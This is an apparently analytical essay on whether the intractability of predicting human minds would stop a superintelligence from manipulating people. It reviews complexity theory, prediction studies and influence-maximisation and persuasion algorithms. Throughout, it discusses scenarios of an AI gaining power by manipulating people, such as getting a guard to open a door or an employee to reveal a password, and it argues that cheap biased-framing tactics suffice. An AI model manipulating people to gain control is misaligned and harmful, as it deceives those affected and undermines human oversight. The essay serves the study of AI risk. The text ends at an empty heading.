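# Influencing people without predicting them: cognitive biases, cheap manipulation and AI risk

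## What is the claim, and which objection does it answer?

Predicting what a person will do and changing what people do are different tasks. Suppose a fraudster sends the same message to 100,000 addresses, and each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying. The fraudster cannot tell who will pay. The best guess about any recipient is that they will ignore the message, and that guess is wrong about everyone who pays. The total is far easier to forecast. If the recipients decide independently, about 100 will pay, and in roughly 19 out of 20 such mailings the number will be between 80 and 120.

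This difference matters in a dispute about the risks of artificial intelligence. In several accounts of how an AI system could become dangerous, it acts through people, for instance by persuading an employee to reveal a password. Some critics answer that the human mind is too complicated for any computer to model exactly, so even a superintelligence (a system far better than humans at nearly every mental task) could not manipulate people reliably. One reply is that manipulators have never needed such a model. Con artists, advertisers and present-day chatbots use simple methods that work on many people.

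### The objection

The objection comes from a more general argument about the limits of computing. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reports two versions of it. One comes from the novelist Ramez Naam, who doubts that an AI could rapidly improve itself, because most interesting problems get disproportionately harder as they get bigger. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself, since the square root of 2 is about 1.41. That successor could design one only 19% more intelligent than itself, and the gains would keep shrinking, together approaching a doubling of the first AI's intelligence.

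Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argues more loosely that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, and that intelligence is a large collection of tasks of very different complexity. He counted interpreting body language among the tasks that are nearly impossible for machines, now and for the foreseeable future. Gwern points out that Myhrvold's examples of what machines do well, chess and Go, undercut his argument because both games are computationally hard in the sense he means.

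In Gwern's fuller version of the general argument, most tasks facing an intelligent agent are of a kind that any computer can solve only at small sizes. The best agent will therefore solve slightly larger problems than its rivals, earn slightly larger rewards and change the world only slightly. Gwern considers each of these steps questionable or false. For example, a slight edge on each move of a chess game adds up to almost certain victory.

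None of this is about manipulation. An essay written in 2025 and published by an investment firm, Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, comes closer. It complains that people who worry about superintelligence grant it "godlike computational powers" and skip ahead to whether it can deceive humans into serving it or seize the power grid. The essay's answer is that hard problems box in every machine, however clever. It gives no argument that deceiving humans is one of those hard problems. Someone who wanted to extend the complexity argument to cover that step would have to say something like this:

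1. To take power through people, an AI system must manipulate them.
2. To manipulate people reliably, it must predict what they will do.
3. Predicting a human mind exactly is intractable for any computer.
4. So this route to power is closed, even to a superintelligence.

The reply denies premise 2. Readers can assess this denial better once they know what "intractable" means and how strongly complexity theory supports premise 3.

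### What a complexity result says

Computational complexity theory studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The theorist Lance Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than checking every group of 300.

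Smaller examples show why that is a problem. Among 20 people there are 184,756 possible groups of ten, which a laptop can go through in a moment. Among 40 people there are about 138 billion groups of twenty, and among 60 people about 118 quadrillion groups of thirty. Checking any one group is still easy, because a group of thirty contains only 435 pairs, and you just look up whether the two people in each pair are friends.

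NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares them to jigsaws, which may take a painstaking search to solve, though anyone can see whether the pieces fit. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently discovered that some problems in NP are as hard as any in the class, so a fast method for one of them would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no more quickly than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. The friendship problem is NP-hard, and so is the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour through a list of cities.

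No one has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem or proved that none exists. Whether one exists is the question of whether P equals NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%.

NP-hardness concerns only methods that return the exact answer on every instance, including the most difficult ones, which may be rare. Gwern notes that programs have found the shortest tour through as many as 85,900 cities. Fortnow remarked in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that people who don't go looking for hard problems will rarely run into one they can't solve. The hardness of finding the shortest tour also doesn't establish how hard it is to find one that is nearly as short.

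A result about growth can also change a theory a great deal without affecting any problem that people solve in practice. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. The conjecture held that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, $n$. The method in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) takes time $2^{o(n)}$, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm still amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

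### Is a mind intractable, and does it matter?

Nobody has proved that predicting a person is NP-hard. A proof would need a formal statement of the problem, with a size that can grow, and it is unclear what that size would be. It could be the number of neurons, the length of the forecast, or the range of things someone might say to the person.

The case for premise 3 rests more on physics and missing data. Naam observes that modelling molecules exactly means solving the Schrödinger equation, which is hopeless for more than a few electrons. He also describes an IBM simulation of 1.6 billion simplified neurons, about as many as in a cat's brain by his reckoning, that ran about 600 times slower than real time while leaving out much of what real neurons do. A forecaster would also need the wiring of one particular brain. The best non-invasive scanners that Naam knew of could make out nothing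 smaller than a clump of about 10,000 neurons, and the methods that do show single connections involve slicing up the brain. These figures are old, and Naam accepts that a good model of a brain might not need so much detail, since engineers simulate bridges accurately without simulating every molecule. Still, forecasting step by step exactly what a particular person will say and do looks far out of reach, and the reply can grant this.

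The argument is weak because the word "exactly" appears in premise 3 but not in premise 2. If reliable manipulation requires exact prediction, the conclusion follows, but it also follows that human con artists cannot succeed, since none has ever had an exact model of anybody. If reliable manipulation requires only a rough idea of how people tend to react, the intractability of exact prediction is irrelevant. The critic then needs a separate argument that even a rough idea is too hard to obtain, and complexity theory does not supply one.

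"Reliably" is also ambiguous. It can mean succeeding with a particular person on a given occasion, or succeeding with a dependable share of many people. The fraudster with the mailing list is reliable only in the second sense. A critic could fairly insist that taking power sometimes requires the first. Premise 2 is more plausible on that reading, but the manipulator would still need only a good forecast of that person's next decision, which is much less than a simulation of a mind.

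Scott Aaronson makes a parallel point about the general argument in a passage that Gwern quotes. To defeat humanity, robots would have to be smarter than humans, with "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution supplied, but they would not have to solve arbitrary NP problems quickly.

### Heuristics and biases

A heuristic is a simple rule that usually gives a good enough answer with little time or effort. For example, someone in a cafeteria queue might take the first acceptable dish they see instead of comparing everything on offer. A manager who puts the salad at eye level is relying on people to choose this way.

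A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement that many people share, often the by-product of a useful heuristic. For example, there is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that it has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that it has a 10% fatality rate, although the two rates are equivalent. Judging news by whether it sounds good or bad is a reasonable shortcut in most conversations, but here it lets the wording influence a decision that should depend on the odds.

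Such errors are systematic, which matters to the argument because a manipulator would have to study each target separately if everyone erred in a different direction. When most people err in the same direction, a surgeon who has never met a patient can know which wording makes consent more likely, without knowing whether that patient will consent. Manipulators also use heuristics, such as keeping whichever wording brought in the most money, which they can do without a theory of anyone's mind.

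### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Influence is any way of changing what people believe or do without force, and persuasion is influence through communication. Some persuasion is entirely honest. For example, a caller who wants a retired woman to move her savings might send her an accurate comparison of interest rates and let her think it over. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, calls this rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up when she examines it.

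He might instead keep stressing that the offer ends tonight, which could even be true, hoping that the rush will stop her from thinking. That is manipulation, which Akbulut and colleagues define as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, whether by exploiting heuristics and biases or by misrepresenting information. If he pretends to be calling from her bank, he is deceiving her, which means deliberately causing a false belief. Under the DeepMind definitions, deception is a special case of manipulation. If he threatens to hurt her unless she pays, that is coercion, the forced restriction of someone's choices.

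Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as manipulation. Robert Noggle surveys their attempts to define it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). On many accounts, manipulation bypasses reason, often because the target does not notice it. That fits the surgeon's choice of words but not nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss. On other accounts, manipulation is trickery that leaves the target with a faulty belief, an unwarranted emotion or misdirected attention. Iago's treatment of Othello is the standard example, but peer pressure can work without any trick. Other philosophers see manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, which covers peer pressure and nagging but not Iago's quieter methods. A definition that joins these accounts with "or" covers more of the cases but does not explain what the cases have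 in common.

Even the everyday examples are disputed. Some defenders of nudges, which are small changes in presentation meant to steer people toward better choices, argue that a surgeon has to mention either survival or death first, so choosing the order on purpose cannot be manipulative. Noggle replies in his article that a passenger on a packed subway car is bound to bump into people, but this does not entitle him to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door.

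Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works by bypassing or weakening the target's reasoning. Borderline cases matter little for the question of power, because premise 1 is too narrow anyway. An AI system that gained control over people by honest argument, or by paying them, would still have gained control. The distinction between manipulation and other influence matters more for judging the wrong done to the target and for choosing a defence. It is also difficult to draw in an experiment. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" because honest and manipulative tactics may both have contributed to the change.

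The strength of the reply then depends on how much influence simple methods give and how much an AI would need for the arguments about AI risk to hold. Experiments usually report influence as an average effect, which is the difference between the mean outcome in a group that received some treatment and the mean in a control group, often in percentage points. If 40% of the control group agree with a statement and 45% of the treated group do, the effect is 5 points. An effect of that size would decide many elections, but it would be of little use to a system that needed one particular guard to open a door.

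## How well can anyone predict what a particular person will do?

Suppose an AI system needs a particular guard to open a door. To predict exactly what he will do, it has to infer what he believes and wants from the little it has seen of him, which can take an impossible amount of computation. It also needs facts about him that nobody has recorded. A faster computer helps with the inference but can't supply the missing facts, so premise 3 is strongest when it rests on both difficulties.

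### Inferring beliefs and goals

Computer scientists often represent this kind of inference with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts with arrows from causes to effects. Each fact has a table giving its probability for every state of its causes. A network for the guard might include whether he takes the visitor for a contractor, whether he fears his supervisor and whether he wants to go home. Once he asks to see a badge, the network determines new probabilities for the other facts. The obvious way to calculate them is to add up the probabilities of all the combinations of facts that fit what he did. With 30 yes-or-no facts there are about a billion combinations, and with 60 about a billion billion.

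Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. His proof turns any 3-SAT problem into a network in which one fact has a probability above zero only if the problem has a solution, so a fast method for every network would also solve 3-SAT fast. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that even approximating a probability with a guaranteed fixed margin of error is NP-hard.

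Inferring goals has the same problem. The psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people infer others' goals by planning in reverse. An observer asks which goals would have led a roughly rational person to act as this person did, and weighs each goal by how likely it was beforehand. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues found that this model is intractable in its general form.

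Van Rooij's group concluded from this that people's brains must be solving a restricted version of the problem, since people read one another's goals in seconds. That conclusion does not help the critic. The group looked for restrictions that would make the model tractable, such as a small number of possible goals. Restrictions on the network can help just as much. If no fact in the diagram has more than one direct cause, the work grows only in proportion to the number of facts. A network of 60 yes-or-no facts then needs 59 small tables of four numbers each, which a computer can process instantly.

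Predicting what the guard at the door will do is a fairly restricted problem. He can open it, refuse or phone someone, and only a few motives are likely to matter. A model limited to those options and motives will leave things out and sometimes be wrong about him. The intractability results rule out a fast method that is right about every mind such a network could describe, but they do not show how often a crude model would be wrong about an ordinary guard. That has to be measured by experiment.

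### Facts that computation cannot supply

A forecaster with unlimited computing power would still be working from incomplete measurements. In some systems small gaps in the measurements soon ruin the forecast. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, base an argument about the limits of intelligence on such systems, which physicists call chaotic. In a chaotic system an initial error $\delta_0$ grows exponentially, roughly as $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is a constant of the system. If $\Delta$ is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, the forecast lasts for a time

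$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

Because the length of a useful forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, better measurement helps little. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. After roughly ten days, weather simulations do worse than the historical average for the place and date. Quantum uncertainty also sets a minimum initial error that no intelligence can reduce.

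It is unclear how far this applies to people. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some circumstances and not in others. It is not known whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty into different decisions. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain "precise, long-term control" of someone. That may be right, but getting someone to open a door this evening doesn't require very precise or long-term control.

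They also grant that the statistics of a simple chaotic system can be predictable even when its path is not. Nobody can forecast the weather in Chicago on a given day next January, but it will probably be cold. In some other chaotic systems, the statistics themselves drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has limits and that predicting further ahead can require exponentially more measurements. But this does not imply that humans are near those limits. Sotala reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions whose experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, livestock judges, soil judges and chess masters do well. Those who do badly include clinical psychologists, parole officers, personnel selectors, court judges and student admissions staff,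 nearly all of whom judge people for a living. Shanteau attributed the difference partly to feedback. A weather forecaster repeats the same task and soon learns whether the forecast was right, which rarely happens to a parole officer. So we can't tell from the list whether people are inherently hard to predict or whether these professions have had a poor chance to learn.

### Predicting lives from thousands of facts

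A fairer test gives many forecasters excellent data and scores them all in the same way. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) ran such a test, the Fragile Families Challenge, and reported it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The data came from a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000, using tests, home visits and interviews with the children, their parents and their teachers. The organisers released 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. For half of the families they also released six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit, the household's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted, a parent had lost a job or a parent had taken part in job training. Teams had to predict these outcomes for families whose outcomes they had not seen,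 and 160 teams made valid entries.

The organisers scored the entries with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because $R^2$ is based on squared errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error was about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average for every child, and a score of 0.05 means it was less than 3% smaller.

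Sophisticated methods added little. The organisers' benchmark was a regression on four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome or something close to it, measured at age nine. The best entries beat this benchmark only somewhat, and many did worse. The entries' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview that accuracy seemed to vary much more between children than between methods. He doubted that "some magical 13,001st variable" would make a big difference, though he was less sure about data on a million times more families.

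The six outcomes the organisers picked do not seem to have been unusually difficult to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tried to predict 484 outcomes for the same families, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median $R^2$ was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Complex models added little. Across all outcomes, their median gain over a regression on a single variable was 0.01, and even for height, the child's sex and height at age nine predicted almost as well as the full procedure.

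The Netherlands is an easier place to judge whether more data would help, because its government keeps detailed records on the whole population. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. One set of models learned from the official records of about four million people. Another learned from a survey of fewer than a thousand people, which included questions about their values, their relationships and whether they wanted children.

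The best model built on official records identified 64% of the people who went on to have a child, and 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did. The best survey model identified 66%, and 91% of the people it picked had a child. The two groups differed in how common births were, but the survey model also predicted better when Sivak and colleagues ran both models on the same people. Once a model had official records on about 100,000 people, adding records on more people hardly improved its predictions. Neither a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's chatbots) trained on people's life histories nor a large language model adapted to the task beat an older method based on decision trees.

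Asking people whether and when they intended to have a child predicted births well. A model that used only those answers beat 62% of the entries that used the whole survey. Its F1 score, which combines the share of births found with the share of predicted births that happened, was 0.64, against 0.76 for the best entry. Sivak and colleagues also simulated the luck involved in conception, miscarriage and failed contraception. In their simulation, even a model with perfect information about everything else would score only between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey group, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The gap between 0.76 and that limit comes from imperfect data, imperfect methods and kinds of luck that the simulation left out.

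### Why good data fail

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, visited 40 of the American families to find out what the models had missed. They split the expected squared error of any prediction into two parts:

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big] + E\big[(\hat f(X)-E[Y\mid X])^2\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, such as a child's grades, $X$ is all the data about that child, and $\hat f(X)$ is the prediction. The first term on the right is the spread of outcomes among children with identical data. The researchers call it irreducible error because no method that uses the same data can remove it. The other term is learning error, the gap between the prediction and the true average for such children.

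The interviews revealed facts missing from the data. A girl given the pseudonym Bella had a stable early childhood. After the data ended at age nine, her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles, who attended an online school, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. That term he had been studying in the basement, where he often played video games, and his grades recovered after his mother sent him back upstairs. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she felt "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house.

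Collecting more facts about each person reduces irreducible error but can make learning harder. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be $2^{12942}$ possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. The training data will therefore almost certainly contain no two children who match on every variable, so a model has to estimate which differences matter.

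This is good evidence for premise 3 as a claim about how lives turn out. It is weaker evidence about manipulation, because unexpected events are likely over six years, and a manipulator often needs to know only what someone will do in the next few minutes. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that prediction might be much better over a very short time, such as a day, or when a person's past behaviour is a good guide to the same behaviour later. Both conditions hold when predicting whether the guard who has opened the door to every delivery driver this year will open it to the next one.

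### Predicting the next choice

Short-term choices in experiments are easier to predict, though much more so for groups than for individuals. *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks* (Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi, 2022) used 8,257 records of people playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. Lin and colleagues trained a neural network with only two layers of five units to predict each player's next move. Its predictions matched the share of players who cooperated in each round almost exactly, though it had not been trained to do so. Its predictions for individual players were less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for a standard statistical model.

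The most ambitious model of this kind is Centaur, which *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* introduced in 2025. A team led by Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz built it by further training an open-weight language model on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They wanted a single model to replace theories that each cover one kind of task. Prospect theory, for instance, describes how people choose between gambles but not how they learn or explore.

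Centaur predicts a person's next choice in an experiment from the instructions and that person's earlier choices. In tests on people whose data it had not been trained on, it beat specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. Its average score amounts to giving a probability of about 64% to the choice the person actually made, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. This is an improvement, but any single choice remains quite uncertain. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the remaining error a better model could remove, because that depends on how often the same person would choose differently if the experiment were repeated.

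Joon Sung Park and colleagues measured people's consistency in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered surveys as that person. The participants took the same surveys twice, two weeks apart. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, people repeated their earlier answer about 81% of the time. The simulated copies matched the person's answer about 69% of the time, which is 85% as often as people matched their own. Copies given only a few demographic facts matched it 71% as often as people did.

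So two hours of conversation improved the model's predictions about an individual, but a few demographic facts had already provided most of the accuracy. Agreement of 69% can also sound more impressive than it is. If two-thirds of the public give the same answer to a question, a forecaster who always guesses that answer will be right two-thirds of the time without knowing anything about the individuals. In economic games, where participants decided how to divide money or whether to trust a partner, the interviews gave no clear advantage over simpler descriptions. The copies were best at predicting group results. When Park's team ran five published experiments on both the people and the copies, the effect sizes in the two groups had a correlation of 0.98.

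Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues gave such copies, often called digital twins, a harder test in 2025. They built a twin of each person in a panel of Americans from that person's detailed earlier survey answers, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on both the people and the twins. The average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's answer was about 0.2. Squaring it gives 0.04, about as weak as the poorer results in the Fragile Families Challenge. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. Detailed personal data made the twins better at ranking people by score, but hardly improved predictions of exact answers or of the group's average.

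The last of those findings is a reason to doubt that a language model will know a group's tendencies if nobody has measured them. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) studied this with two of the biases that manipulators can exploit. These were the framing effect, as when a surgeon quotes a survival rate instead of a fatality rate, and status quo bias, in which people favour an option because they already have it. After a short conversation, a chatbot gave each of 1,648 participants a decision to make, such as whether an assistant professor should stay at one college or move to another. Pilli and Nallur then asked several language models to predict each participant's choice.

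The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 varied widely by task. On a budgeting decision, it was right 72% of the time whether or not it had any information about the person. On a choice between restaurants, it was right 48% of the time with full information, no better than a coin toss. On a choice between driving and public transport, it was right 34% of the time from the question alone, 47% with demographic facts and a prompt to respond as a participant, and 63% when it also had the transcript of the preceding conversation.

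That last increase in accuracy apparently came from the chatbot's side of the conversation, which was much the same for everyone in a given condition, and not from anything the model learned about individuals. When Pilli and Nallur replaced the participants' replies in the transcripts with random text, accuracy hardly changed. Each participant made the decision only once, so the experiment could not measure how often people would have decided differently a second time.

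At the group level, GPT-4.1 showed a bias in every case where people showed a significant one, but also in half of the cases where people did not, so it was right in nine of twelve comparisons. It also exaggerated the size of the bias. In the college example, the effect on people after a simple conversation was about as large as a shift from 39% to 61% choosing an option, while the effect on the model was about as large as a shift from 1% to 99%. GPT-5, a newer and generally more capable model, was right in only four of the twelve. A manipulator who relied on either model would often know which way people lean but not how far, and would do better to test the wording on real people.

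### Groups and single acts

Group averages are easier to predict because much of what makes individuals unpredictable cancels out. Bella's bad luck lowers the average grade a little, and another child's good luck raises it. Lundberg and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate a group's average well even when its members vary widely. Something similar happens when a forecast covers many acts by one person. As they expected, Cantrell and colleagues found that composite measures, such as a hardship score built from 11 questions, were slightly more predictable than single items, with a median $R^2$ of 0.06 compared with 0.02.

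The fraudster with the mailing list could forecast the total for the same reason, but only because the recipients decided independently. Averaging removes only the luck that differs from person to person. If a company's guards read the same news and follow the same rules, their decisions might have a correlation of just 0.01. Even then, the uncertainty about their average would never fall below a tenth of the uncertainty about one guard, however many guards there were. A memo warning all of them about strangers at the door could make the forecast wrong overnight.

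## Why can influence work without accurate prediction?

The person who sends that memo changes the guards' behavior without forecasting what any of them will do. The sender only has to choose between memos, which requires less knowledge. Suppose a friendly memo would get a share $a + u$ of the guards to check badges and a stern one would get a share $b + u$, where $u$ is the effect of everything that influences both results equally, such as morale. Forecasting either share requires knowing $u$, but choosing the better memo only requires knowing whether $a$ is bigger than $b$. If $a$ and $b$ are almost equal, picking the wrong memo barely reduces the share of guards who check badges.

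### Nearly the best choice

Choosing gets harder when there are too many options to compare. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos studied such a case in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003). A company can give free samples to $k$ people in a social network, hoping they will win over their friends, who will win over theirs. In one version, everyone who adopts the product gets a single chance to convert each contact, with a given probability of success for each pair. The company wants to choose the $k$ people whose samples will lead to the most adopters on average.

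Finding the best people to give samples to is NP-hard. The proof starts from the known NP-hard problem of deciding whether some $k$ of a town's clubs together include every resident. Suppose each club has an organiser who always converts every member, and nobody else converts anyone. If $k$ organisers can reach the whole town, they are the best people to give samples to. A fast method that always found the best people would therefore also solve the clubs problem.

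Kempe and colleagues showed that a simple rule, which computer scientists call a greedy method, does well anyway. The company gives the first sample to whoever would bring in the most adopters, then each further sample to whoever would add the most to the total so far.

Suppose every conversation succeeds with probability 0.8. Ann can talk to Bob, Cat and Dan, Eve can talk to Cat and Dan, and Fay can talk to Gus. A sample for Ann produces 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4 adopters on average, compared with 2.6 for Eve and 1.8 for Fay, so Ann gets the first one. Cat and Dan each now have a 20% chance of remaining unconvinced. A sample for Eve would therefore add 1 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.32 adopters on average. One for Fay would still add 1.8, so she gets the second sample even though Eve has more friends.

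The greedy method can miss the best team. Suppose instead that every conversation succeeds and that Hal can talk to four people. Ida can talk to two of those four and to one other person, and Jon can talk to the remaining two and to one other person. Hal brings in five adopters including himself, so the method picks him first. Adding either Ida or Jon then raises the total to seven, but Ida and Jon together would have brought in eight.

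How far short can it fall? Write $\mathrm{OPT}$ for the average number of adopters that the best $k$ people would produce. At any stage, adding all of those $k$ people would close the gap between the current total and $\mathrm{OPT}$. So at least one of them would close $1/k$ of the gap alone, provided that people add no more as a group than the sum of what each would add separately. The greedy method picks someone at least that good, which leaves at most a fraction $1 - 1/k$ of the gap. After $k$ picks,

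$$\text{greedy total} \;\ge\; \left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{k}\right]\mathrm{OPT} \;\ge\; \left(1-\frac{1}{e}\right)\mathrm{OPT} \;\approx\; 0.63\,\mathrm{OPT}.$$

The guarantee is 75% for two samples and about 65% for ten, and it never falls below 63%.

The proviso about groups holds because of diminishing returns. We can toss the coins for all the possible conversations in advance and erase every link where the conversation would fail. Each person then reaches a fixed set of others along the remaining links. A new recipient adds only people whom the earlier recipients haven't reached, so there are fewer left to add when the earlier recipients have reached more. This is true for every set of coin tosses, so it is also true of the average.

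The method requires only the average number of adopters for each set of recipients, not a prediction of who will adopt the product. Kempe and colleagues estimated these averages by simulating the process 10,000 times. In another version of their model, each person adopts once enough of their contacts have done so, and the researchers drew each person's threshold at random because nobody knows the real ones. The same 63% guarantee holds, apart from a small allowance for errors in the simulated averages. If everyone instead has a fixed threshold, such as half their contacts, no fast method can guarantee any useful fraction of the best result unless P equals NP. One sample may then achieve nothing and a second may convert the whole group, so the greedy method has no basis for choosing the first recipient.

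Kempe and colleagues also tried the method on a network of 10,748 physicists, linked by the papers they had written together. There are more than $10^{88}$ ways to choose 30 of them. In the threshold version, picking the physicists with the most links, which needs no simulation, spread the idea about 85% as far as the greedy method did.

These tests used invented probabilities, so they show how well the methods choose physicists, not how easily physicists influence one another. A guarantee of 63% of the best possible result also ensures little influence if that best result is small. When each link had a 1% chance of carrying the idea, each chosen physicist brought in only about three others.

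### Where even rough answers are hard

Some problems of influence have no such shortcut. Several come from Bayesian persuasion, a model introduced by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, in which a sender has information that a receiver wants. The sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal. The receiver knows the rule, draws the correct conclusions from what the sender says and then does what is best for themselves.

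*Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2015) describes Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a prosecutor and a judge. Of 300 defendants, 100 are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is more likely guilty than innocent. The prosecutor gets the most convictions by accusing every guilty defendant and just under half of the innocent ones. Each accused defendant is then slightly more likely to be guilty than innocent, so the judge convicts nearly 200 people, despite knowing the prosecutor's rule and reasoning perfectly.

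The best rule is easy to calculate here, but the work can grow quickly with the number of options. An adviser steering a client among 20 stocks, each with low, moderate or high returns, faces about 3.5 billion combinations of returns. Dughmi and Xu found a fast exact method for when all the stocks have the same odds. When the odds differ, calculating exactly how well the best rule does is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

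But the adviser can come close without that calculation by drawing a random sample of the combinations and working out the best rule for the sample. The result is slightly worse for the adviser, and the client might do slightly better by ignoring the advice.

Persuasion is harder for a sender who must tell everybody the same thing. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2020) gives an example with three voters, whom we can picture living in three different towns. A candidate's plan will help one town and hurt the other two. Each voter values the plan at +1 if it helps their town and −1 if it doesn't, and values the rival candidate at −1/4. Only the candidate knows which town will benefit. If he says nothing, each voter expects −1/3 from him and votes for the rival. If he reveals the town, he gets one vote. His best strategy is to pick one of the two losing towns at random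 and truthfully announce that it will not benefit. Voters in the other two towns then think their town has an even chance of benefiting, so they expect 0 from him and he wins by two votes to one.

With many voters and many possible facts, such announcements become very hard to find. *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) proved that no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result, not even 1%, unless P equals NP. The result covers simple cases where each receiver has two options and the sender's payoff is the sum of what each persuaded person is worth.

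A sender who can tell different people different things has an easier problem than one who must tell everyone the same thing, and can sometimes achieve far more. A chatbot that talks to people one at a time is in this position. If the sender cares only about how many people agree, Dughmi and Xu's method quickly finds the best private messages. If each extra person is worth less than the one before, a fast method secures about 63% of the best result.

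In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which strengthened many results about the limits of approximation. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the conjecture is roughly that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) explains that it implies that, for a series of optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than one of the main existing techniques. One of these problems is Max Cut, where the goal is to split a group in two so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible are separated. A known fast method is guaranteed to separate about 88% as many pairs as the best split, and guaranteeing noticeably more is now known to be NP-hard.

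The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which supported other barriers, turned out to be false in the same month. Castiglioni and colleagues had assumed it to prove that a sender addressing voters publicly can't quickly find even a roughly optimal message. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow notes that conclusions drawn from the hypothesis may still be true, but they now need another proof. Dughmi and Xu's result about public messages relies on neither conjecture.

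### What the barriers leave open

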